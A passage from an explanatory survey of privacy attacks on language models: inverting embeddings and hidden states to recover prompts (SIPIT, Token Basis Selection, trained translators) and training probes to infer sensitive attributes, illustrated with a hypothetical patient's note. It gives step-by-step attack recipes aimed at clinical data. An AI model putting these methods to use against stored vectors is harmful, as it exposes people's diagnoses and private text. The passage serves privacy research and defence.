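| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are far below 92 per cent, probably in large part because the search was weaker. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one draft at a time, and the rates for GTR-base are low too. The test texts also differed, so the lower rates don't show that embeddings have become safer.

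The figure for health-related text comes from instructions that contained words such as "doctor" or "symptom", not from clinical notes. Many followed stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", and a model that has learned such patterns could complete many of them with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well the model guesses without an embedding, or count how many names and numbers it recovered. Nobody could guess Keller's name and age from the rest of her note, so the chance of recovering her line exactly may be much lower than 47 per cent.

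Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Later attacks need less preparation. The survey *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, in which the attacker trains a text generator on their own model's embeddings. A small number of leaked vectors is enough to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Another attack, Zero2Text, needs no leaked vectors for preparation. A general language model writes candidate sentences, and the attacker improves the map while querying the victim's embedding model to score them. All the attacks in the survey require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A clinic that uses a commercial embedding service cannot rely on this requirement for protection, because the attacker can buy access to the same service.

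### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Hidden states for every token give an attacker far more information than a single embedding does. It was not obvious that these states preserve the whole text, because several operations inside a model discard information. Normalisation, for example, can turn two vectors that differ only in length into the same vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole still gives different prompts different hidden states, with negligible exceptions. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the last layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. If a developer draws the starting weights at random and trains for any finite number of steps $T$, then with probability one

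$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T).$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states. With the prompts fixed, this distance depends only on the weights.
2. The distance is a very smooth function of the weights, because the model combines only smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials. A function of this type, called real-analytic, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.
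3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, weights that pass the last token's embedding straight through will do. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.
4. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have no chance of landing on a set with no volume. The number of possible prompts is finite, so this remains true for all pairs of prompts together.
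5. A training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none. The trained weights therefore avoid the exceptions too.

Someone can still build an exception deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The proof also idealises training. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

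Experiments nevertheless agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical states among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

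The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits but doesn't give a way to find it, so Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm called SIPIT to find the prompt. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works because the hidden state at each position in this kind of language model depends only on the tokens up to and including that position.

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Maria", "takes" and "lithium", and a user has submitted "Maria takes lithium". The attacker has three hidden states and proceeds as follows:

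1. Run the model on "Maria", "takes" and "lithium" separately. Only "Maria" gives the first observed state.
2. Keep "Maria" and run "Maria Maria", "Maria takes" and "Maria lithium". Only "Maria takes" gives the second observed state.
3. Keep "Maria takes" and try the same three words again. Only "lithium" gives the third state.

This takes at most nine tests, although the vocabulary allows 27 prompts of three words. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the attacker needs at most $T \times |V|$ tests, whereas there are $|V|^T$ possible prompts.

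Real vocabularies are large, so it matters which tokens the attacker tries first. SIPIT puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and uses gradients to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. It then tests the token whose embedding is nearest to that vector. If the hidden states don't match, it rules that token out and continues.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random sequences, so the method does not rely on the text making sense. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 140 times as long, so the attack needs gradients to be practical. Its accuracy comes from checking each token against the observed state.

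Nikolaou and colleagues also attacked versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. SIPIT again made no errors. For Mistral, it tried on average about 61 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries (0.19 per cent) at each position, or 610 for the whole prompt. For Llama, it tried about 270 of 128,255 entries (0.21 per cent) at each position, or 2,700 for the prompt. Without gradients to guide the search, the worst case would be 320,000 tests for Mistral and 1.3 million for Llama. The attack took on average about two minutes for Mistral and nine for Llama, which is feasible for anyone with one powerful graphics card.

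The same approach may work on the keys and values that chat services cache, because an attacker with the model's weights could compute them for each candidate token and compare the results with the cache. The theorem does not cover this case. An attacker who stole a commercial provider's cache would also need the provider's encryption key and usually its secret weights.

### What a slower search reveals

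Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also search with gradients, but test real tokens only after the gradient search at each position. They first adjust a vector until its hidden state matches the observed one. They then test the vocabulary entries nearest to that vector, in order of distance, and accept the first that reproduces the observed state.

They attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts from the web. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of the prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 per cent. In most of the earlier failures, therefore, the right token was a little too far down the list. SIPIT remains the better attack. On 100 of these prompts, it was 100 per cent accurate and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their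 attack at the more thorough setting was 96 per cent accurate and took about 31 seconds per token.

The slower method is more useful for studying errors. After a wrong token, the computed states no longer match the observed ones at that position or later, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated mismatch is about ten billion times larger than for a correct recovery. An attacker can therefore tell whether the recovered text is right without seeing the original, which is usually not possible when extracting training text by sampling.

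Recovery failed most often on "the", "and", "of" and the comma, and rarely on names, technical terms and digits. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding table, where common words lie close together and are easy to confuse. But they don't adjust the failure counts for how common each token is, so "the" would probably top the list even if every token were equally hard to recover. If they are right, the words that reveal most about Keller, such as her name and her drug, are among the easiest to recover.

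### Longer prompts and larger models

Dong and colleagues recover all the tokens of a prompt together. The first of their attacks that use the model's weights, Embedding Recovery, starts with a blank vector at every position and adjusts all the vectors until the model's hidden states match the observed ones. It then replaces each vector with the closest entry in the embedding table.

This works for shallow layers. In deeper ones, the gradients have to pass back through many layers and can become enormous, which makes the search unstable. The second attack, Token Basis Selection, avoids this by narrowing the search. It builds each vector as a weighted sum of about 4,000 fixed basis vectors and adjusts only the weights, which it keeps within bounds. An older method gave each vocabulary entry an adjustable weight, which requires more than 120,000 weights per position in Llama 3. It recovered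 no correct tokens even from the second layer of Llama 2.

Dong and colleagues compared their attacks with earlier ones on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, submitted to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table reports token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovered. A perfect score is 100.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
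|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Hidden states, layer 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Hidden states, layer 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Hidden states, layer 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 (last) | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |
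| Scores for the next token | Earlier trained attack | 25.4% | 75.2 |
| Output text | Earlier trained attack | 16.2% | 75.9 |

The low figures for the last layer are due to the search, not to a loss of information about the prompt in deeper layers. The model computes its scores and output text from the last layer's hidden states, so those states must contain at least as much information about the prompt as the output does. Yet the attacks on the scores and text did better. The nearly perfect results on GPT-2's last layer also support this explanation.

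With adjusted settings, Token Basis Selection also works on long prompts. Dong and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 86.88. For the 25 longest prompts in each of two sets of medical questions, the best average scores were 97.9 and 96.7. None of these recoveries was exact. In one, "boyfriend" replaced "friend" because the two words have similar embeddings. A reader would still learn nearly everything in such a text but could not be sure of any single word. The F1 score also does not distinguish a missing comma from a missing drug name.

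The risk also varies between models. Applied to the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of similar size, the same attack exactly recovered 64 per cent of the longest prompts in a set of coding problems. Dong and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two models compute attention differently, but did not test this.

### Attacks without the model's weights

Dong and colleagues assume that an attacker without the weights, such as an auditor, can still submit their own texts and collect the resulting hidden states. This allows two approaches.

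The first relies on many deployed models being modified versions of public ones. Hidden states from related models resemble each other, and small networks trained to recognise them identified the original public model almost perfectly among Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The attacker then fine-tunes a copy of that public model to imitate the secret model's hidden states, and runs the search on the copy. This worked poorly on mental-health questions, where token F1 was 43 for a medical version of Llama 3 and 31 for Llama 3.1, which Meta had modified more heavily. Small differences between the copy and the real model are enough to lead the search to the wrong tokens.

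The second approach treats inversion as translation. The attacker trains a T5 model on pairs of hidden states and texts, then uses it to reconstruct text from new hidden states. T5 exactly recovered 61 per cent of short prompts similar to its training data from the middle layer of Llama 3.1, so keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection for such prompts. The rate fell to 13 per cent for longer prompts from another collection, which averaged 89 tokens, and to zero for prompts averaging 177 tokens.

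An attacker can train the translation model without medical records. After training on about 9,500 general instructions, it recovered long mental-health questions put to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a token F1 of 91. The score was only 60 for coding problems, which resemble ordinary instructions less. Unlike the gradient search, which leaves visibly garbled words, the translation model writes fluent text but sometimes omits whole sentences, so an attacker may not notice that anything is missing.

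### Margins, noise and rounding

Proving that each prompt has its own hidden state may have little practical importance by itself. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that almost any current model gives a different output for each text in a finite dataset, if only because the vectors have so many dimensions. It proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can feasibly find and run the inverse. A cryptographic hash fails this test because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash alone, even though two files practically never have the same hash. An attacker with the weights and the hidden states at every position can feasibly recover the text by solving one position at a time, though this depends on how precisely the attacker sees the hidden states.

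The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, while real hidden states contain rounding errors and may contain added noise. What matters is how far apart the states of competing tokens lie. For a known beginning $\pi$, Nikolaou and colleagues define the margin as the smallest distance between the hidden states that any two next tokens would produce:

$$\Delta_\pi = \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h(\pi, v) - h(\pi, v') \rVert.$$

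If noise moves the observed state by less than $\Delta_\pi / 2$, the true token still gives the closest match, and SIPIT will find it. Suppose the margin $\Delta_\pi$ is 1, so the attack tolerates any error below 0.5. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, an error of 0.01 in each gives a total error of 0.64, which exceeds that tolerance, because the total grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. SIPIT is then no longer guaranteed to find the true token, but the attack does not necessarily fail. The noise may not push the state towards a wrong token, and an attacker can use the surrounding words to choose between close matches.

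Von Strauss applies similar reasoning to rounding. If a server rounds each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden state to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, different prompts are certain to keep different states as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between the unrounded states of any two prompts in the set. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, rounding to 8 bits produced no identical states. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each number, produced 1,713 matching pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Even this severe rounding left most prompts distinguishable, although that does not prove that an attacker could recover them.

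The SIPIT results on 4-bit models do not answer this question, because Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights, not the hidden states. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, and an attacker who has a copy of it can reproduce its hidden states. Rounding the weights also increased the minimum distance between the final states of different prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues write that this distance more than doubled, but their own figures for 4-bit weights show increases of about 80 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Mistral.

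### Why a single final vector is harder

An attacker who has the hidden state at every position can confirm the first token before looking for the second. If the attacker has only the last hidden state, each test requires a guess at the whole prompt, because that state depends on every token. For a ten-token prompt and Mistral's vocabulary, this raises the worst case from 320,000 tests to about $10^{45}$. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last state identifies the prompt, but they leave open how to recover the exact text from it efficiently.

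Very long prompts can't all have unique hidden states when a computer stores the numbers with limited precision. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of those prompts must share one. The model accepts prompts more than 30 times that long. Two real clinical notes are still very unlikely to have the same final hidden state, because ordinary prose is much more predictable than random tokens.

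An attacker can still recover much of a prompt's meaning from one vector. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, trained a T5 model on about 2.5 million prompts and the final hidden states they produced in Llama 3.2 1B. They then attacked a small computer running Llama, estimating the hidden states from physical measurements of the device rather than reading them from its memory. Running a model locally therefore does not guarantee that its hidden states stay private.

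The recovered prompts had a similar meaning to the originals and contained the sensitive keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests, but the wording differed. An instruction to say "hello coping" and nothing else came back as "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." The tests favoured the attacker because the model was always about to output the keyword, so its final state had to represent that word strongly. A detail from the middle of a long note would probably be harder to recover.

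Even a model's next-token probabilities may identify the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the uniqueness theorem to these probabilities. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, an attack on next-token scores recovered a quarter of the short prompts exactly. Such attacks, like Vec2Text, learn from many training examples which texts are likely. They use this to fill in what the vector leaves unclear, so they do best on predictable text.

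Recovering text from a single vector is much easier for an attacker who already knows most of the text. If only the drug's name is missing from Keller's note, an attacker with the weights can try each candidate name and see which one reproduces the final hidden state, much as an attacker can test candidates for a secret in the training data.

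## Inferring sensitive attributes, and how the result depends on the attacker

An insurer that steals the vectors for Maria Keller's note may want to know only whether she has bipolar disorder. A small classifier can sometimes infer this even when inversion would fail to recover the note's exact wording, for example because the insurer has only a single embedding or cannot run the model.

### Training a probe

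The attack is ordinary supervised learning, with vectors in place of text:

1. Collect texts about people whose attribute the attacker already knows, such as 1,000 notes with confirmed diagnoses.
2. Run these texts through the model that produced the stolen vectors, and save the hidden state or embedding of each one.
3. Train a probe to predict the diagnosis from the vector.
4. Test the probe on people who were not in the training set, and compare its accuracy with the base rate, here the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.
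5. Apply the probe to the stolen vectors.

Most probes are logistic regressions. Such a probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{bipolar} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the attacker has only 4,097 values to learn, which takes seconds on a laptop. This linear probe adds up evidence from each number separately, so it cannot treat one number differently depending on the value of another. An attacker who needs to capture such interactions can use a small neural network instead.

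The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If four in five of the clinic's patients do not have bipolar disorder, a probe with 80 per cent accuracy may be doing no better than one that always predicts its absence. And if some of Keller's notes are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can learn to identify her by her job and repeat the diagnosis it was trained on.

### Models that learn more than their task

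Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained small classifiers, each for one narrow task, and then tried to infer other attributes from the last hidden layer. They say a model is overlearning when it learns to recognise attributes its task does not require. Their attacker used a small neural network as the probe and had half as many labelled examples as the model's training set.

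| Data | Task of the model | Attribute the attacker inferred | Base rate | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Estimated risk of death | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Tweets | Age of the author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp reviews | Score from 1 to 5 | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
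| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |

Part of the gain is unsurprising because each person in the FaceScrub collection has one recorded gender, so a gender classifier narrows the search. But this could at most double the base rate, to about 3 per cent, and the attack identified the right person a third of the time. An author's age similarly narrows the list of tweeters. The Yelp result is not affected in this way, because any reviewer can give any score.

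Leaving an attribute out of the training data did not hide it. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and then gave them faces of four races. A probe inferred race from the resulting vectors with an accuracy of 60.8 to 62.0 per cent, almost the same as for the model trained on all four. The lower layers learned similar visual features early in training, whether the task was to recognise gender or something more sensitive. They conjecture that varied training data push a model towards such general features. If so, a developer cannot tell from the training labels what a model's vectors reveal.

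Few attackers would have half a training set's worth of labels. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, assumed an attacker with far fewer, who wants to identify the author of a sentence from its embedding and has only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. They drew between 100 and 800 authors from a collection of books, trained a linear probe, and counted a success when the true author was among its five best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time with 100 authors and 0.6 per cent with 800.

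The researchers compared the probe with a neural network trained on the same labelled sentences as plain text. With the most revealing embeddings, the attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as both this baseline and attacks on other types of embedding. The attack worked well on these embeddings because developers had trained the embedding model to give similar vectors to consecutive sentences in a book, which nearly always have the same author. Sentences by one author therefore end up close together, even though learning writing style was not a training goal, and a handful of labels is enough to find the group.

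### Age, gender and education in chat models

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied probes to Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to show users what the model's hidden states encode about them. But a provider or a thief could use the same probes to build profiles of users.

Chen and colleagues had no real conversations with reliable labels, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the last message of each one, they added the sentence "I think the age of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute, and took the hidden state at the final token. They trained a logistic probe for each category on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested it on the rest. In the best layer, accuracy was 98 per cent for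 age, 94 per cent for gender, 96 per cent for education and 97 per cent for socioeconomic status. Random guessing would be 25 per cent accurate for age, which had four categories, and 50 per cent accurate for gender.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker would achieve with real users. The conversations were generated with instructions to reflect the user's gender, which invites stereotypes. When 19 volunteers used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were 58.6 per cent accurate for women and 70.4 per cent accurate for men.

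Even 78 per cent is lower than someone could have scored by ignoring the conversations and giving the same answers for every volunteer. All 19 volunteers had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so answering "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time. The probes did get better as the conversations went on, so they were drawing on what people wrote. But the study does not show that they would have helped an attacker who already knew what sort of people had volunteered.

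A similar problem affects a more recent study of ordinary online writing. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) computed embeddings for more than a million Reddit comments by users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on the embeddings and measured macro-F1, an average over the categories that penalises a classifier for neglecting the rarer one. Averaged over discussion groups, the improvement over always guessing the most common category was 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits.

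However, the baseline, which always names the same group, is very weak. If two groups are equally common, it has a macro-F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin gives 0.50, a lift of 0.17. A lift of 0.25 is therefore only a modest improvement on chance. Agarwalla and Sayer also searched for promising combinations of attribute and discussion group before the final test, so the averages are higher than they would be for randomly chosen combinations.

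The comparison between groups is more informative. Comments in personal finance groups revealed more than comments in a group about a personality type, perhaps because people who ask for money advice describe their lives, in phrases such as "I'm a single male". A reader could learn the attribute from such a comment without a probe.

### Nothing that is not in the text

With the weights fixed, a hidden state depends only on the text. Anyone who has the text and the model can compute it, so it cannot hold facts about Keller that they lack. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the attribute and $h(X)$ the hidden state. Then

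$$I(h(X); Y) \le I(X; Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits an observer with unlimited computing power learns about one variable from seeing the other. The work on exact inversion showed that the final hidden state almost always identifies the prompt, so the two sides are equal in practice.

The weights add knowledge that isn't in the text. A hidden state for "stable on lithium" may reflect the link between lithium and bipolar disorder, which the model learned in training. If the model has memorised another of Keller's notes, the hidden state for her name may reflect that note too. The inequality assumes the observer already has the weights, so it doesn't count this knowledge as a leak from the hidden state. Someone who has the text but not the weights could still learn something from the hidden state.

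How serious the attack is therefore depends on who was meant to have the text. A chat provider that receives Keller's message can read it, or ask a model to describe its author. A probe lets the provider profile millions of users with little compute, but it reveals nothing the provider couldn't already infer from the messages using the model. The server in collaborative inference and the company hosting a search index were never meant to have the text, so they learn something new if they use a probe to infer a diagnosis from the vectors they hold.

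### What a limited attacker can use

Mutual information assumes an observer who can carry out any calculation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Such an observer can use only the predictors in a set $\mathcal{V}$, such as all logistic regressions. A predictor $f$ receives either an observation $x$, such as a text or a vector, or nothing, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for each value of the attribute. Its penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true value, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 90 per cent, 1 bit for 50 per cent and 3.3 bits for 10 per cent.

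The lowest average penalties that any predictor in the set can reach, with and without the observation, are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the difference between them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)}_{\text{penalty without the observation}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{penalty with it}}.$$

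Suppose half of a clinic's patients have bipolar disorder. Without any vectors, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance for every patient, which has an average penalty of 1 bit. If the best logistic probe reduces the average penalty to 0.4 bits, the vectors contain 0.6 bits of usable information for an attacker limited to such probes. Xu and colleagues require the attacker's set of predictors to include some that ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If the set includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

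The two measures can be as far apart as possible. For example, the clinic could replace each diagnosis with two numbers, each 0 or 1. It sets the first by tossing a coin. The second matches the first if the patient does not have bipolar disorder and differs if they do. Computer scientists call this relation exclusive or (XOR).

| First number | Second number | Bipolar disorder | Estimate of a logistic probe | Estimate of a small network |
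|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | No | 50% | 0% |

Neither number alone predicts the attribute better than chance. If the logistic probe puts more weight on the first number, its estimate improves in one of the rows where that number is 1 and gets worse by at least as much in the other. Training therefore leaves both weights at zero, and the probe is right half the time. A straight line could classify three of the four rows correctly, but the penalty for being confidently wrong about the fourth outweighs the gain. A network with two hidden units can classify all four correctly. If $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, the first unit computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and the second computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$. The first result minus twice the second is 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they match.

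The pair of numbers thus holds one bit of information about the diagnosis, and the network can use all of it while the logistic probe can use none. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that, in neural networks generally, a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information but very little that a linear probe can use.

Encryption is a more familiar example. Suppose the hospital encrypts Keller's note with RSA, a widely used method in which anyone may know the key for encrypting but only the recipient knows the key for decrypting. Given unlimited time, an attacker could compute the note from the encrypted version, so the two have the same mutual information with her diagnosis. No ordinary text classifier could learn anything from the encrypted version, however. If $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of such classifiers and $t$ is decryption,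 Xu and colleagues write

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

So processing can increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same decryption example to explain the measure.

The layers of a language model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers. Those layers put information about the user into a form that a logistic regression can use, though they cannot have added any information of their own.

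For some purposes, it is still right to assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) defines leakage as the most that such an attacker could gain in guessing any attribute. This suits a developer who cannot predict which attribute an attacker will want. But by this standard, Keller's encrypted note leaks as much as the original, even though Liao and colleagues accept that someone who sees only the output of a secure cipher poses no practical risk.

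Averages can also hide large gains about individuals. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a rare disease. Uncertainty about who has it averages only 0.08 bits per patient, so even an attack that identifies every case gains only that much on average. But for each person with the disease, the attacker's estimate rises from 1 to 100 per cent, a gain of 6.6 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative when the observation misleads the predictor. For attributes such as a rare diagnosis, an auditor should check these individual gains as well as the average.

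### Few labels and incomplete knowledge

Usable information measures how well the best predictor in a set can do, but an attacker with few labelled examples may never find that predictor. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from data. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. It is also looser for richer sets of predictors, because a flexible predictor can fit chance patterns in a small sample. With 20 labelled notes, an attacker may do better with a logistic regression than with a large network, even if the network could learn more from 20,000.

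A model trained for another purpose can make up for a shortage of labels. Song and Shmatikov took the classifier that predicts a tweeter's age and trained it further to identify the author, using labelled examples equal to 2 per cent of the original data. The retrained model was 13 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same examples. With five times as many labels, the advantage fell to 7 points. Reusing the model made almost no difference on the health records, possibly because each record was already a short list of 112 yes-or-no features, which left little for the model to add.

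Attackers can also generate their own labeled examples. Chen and colleagues trained their probes only on invented conversations, which anyone can produce in large numbers with a chat model. The drop in accuracy with real users suggests that these labels are less useful than real ones. Still, keeping diagnoses confidential may not protect a hospital's vectors, because an attacker could ask a chat model to write a thousand notes about patients with bipolar disorder and a thousand about patients without it.

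Knowing how common an attribute is helps an attacker infer it. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked an image classifier by first estimating how the attribute was distributed in its training data. They used the estimate to build a balanced set of labelled examples for the probe, and the probe's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 89.4 per cent. A poor result can therefore be due in large part to the attacker's choice of examples. They tested only image models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to text.

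Wrong beliefs hold an attacker back in a way that is possible to calculate. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs Against Limited Adversaries*, consider an attacker who misjudges how the visible data relate to the private attribute. If $Z$ is what the attacker sees, $p$ the true probabilities and $\hat{p}$ the attacker's beliefs, the attacker's average penalty is

$$H(Y \mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{Y \mid Z} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{Y \mid Z}\big).$$

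The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for a fully informed attacker. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's beliefs are from the true probabilities and is never negative. Suppose a vector reveals only that a patient takes lithium, and that nine in ten such patients have bipolar disorder. An attacker who knows this figure has an average penalty of 0.47 bits. One who believes the figure is five in ten has a penalty of 1 bit, so the mistake adds 0.53 bits. A defence that relied on this mistake would fail once the attacker looked up the correct figure in a medical textbook.

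Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions*, limit the attacker's knowledge without saying what it consists of. They argue that differential privacy restricts what an attacker can infer about a person only if the records in a dataset are independent of one another, which is often unrealistic. Relatives, for instance, may share a hereditary disease. In place of independence, they assume that the attacker has at least $b$ bits of uncertainty about the dataset as a whole. If $X_i$ is one person's record and $Z$ is the published result, the worst-case leakage is

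$$\mathcal{L}(b) = \max_i \; \max_{p \,:\, H(X) \ge b} I(X_i; Z).$$

The inner maximum runs over every belief $p$ about the dataset $X$ that leaves the required uncertainty $H(X)$.

The type of knowledge an attacker has matters as well as the amount. Suppose a clinic with ten patients publishes only whether the number with bipolar disorder is odd or even. An attacker who knows nothing has 10 bits of uncertainty, one per patient, and learns nothing about Keller from the result. Another attacker knows only whether the number among the other nine is odd or even. This attacker still has 9 bits of uncertainty and cannot work out any patient's diagnosis from that fact alone, but the published result reveals Keller's. The worst-case leakage is therefore zero at $b = 10$ and a full bit at $b = 9$.

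Wu and colleagues developed algorithms to search for this maximum and tested them on simple noisy channels and on sums of this kind, not on language models. They assume an attacker with limited knowledge but unlimited computing power, so the result holds for any probe the attacker uses. Its weakness is that it depends on the value of $b$, and a hospital cannot measure how uncertain a stranger is about its patients.

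### What a failed attack rules out

If a probe predicts new patients' diagnoses better than the attacker could without the patients' vectors, the vectors leak information about the diagnoses. No later experiment can undo that result, and it applies to every attacker with at least the same access, labels and skill. If one set of predictors contains another, and both can return the base rate, the larger set has at least as much usable information about a diagnosis as the smaller. A success with logistic regression therefore extends to all networks that include it as a special case. A failure supports a much narrower conclusion, because it leaves those networks untested.

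Xu and colleagues tested vectors trained so that one type of predictor, which compares each vector with labelled neighbours, could not infer a sensitive attribute. A simple two-layer network still ranked people by that attribute with an AUC of 0.857. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Across three datasets, vectors usually leaked least to the type of predictor used in training. Song and Shmatikov used a neural network to attack vectors with a defence of this kind and recovered far more than earlier researchers had with logistic regression.

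In *Technical Privacy Metrics*, Wagner and Eckhoff (2018) survey more than eighty ways to measure privacy. They warn that testing a defence against a weak attacker can overstate the protection it gives, and note that two defences are comparable only under the same assumptions about the attacker. A hospital that reports a failed attack should therefore state the type of probe, the number of labels, and the attacker's access to the model and prior knowledge.

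For hidden states, the result depends most on whether the attacker has access to the model's weights. A simple probe may fail to find a sensitive attribute even when the hidden states encode it, but an attacker who can invert them to recover the text doesn't need a probe. An attacker can also keep stolen vectors and test them again as probes improve.

### When the probe does the work

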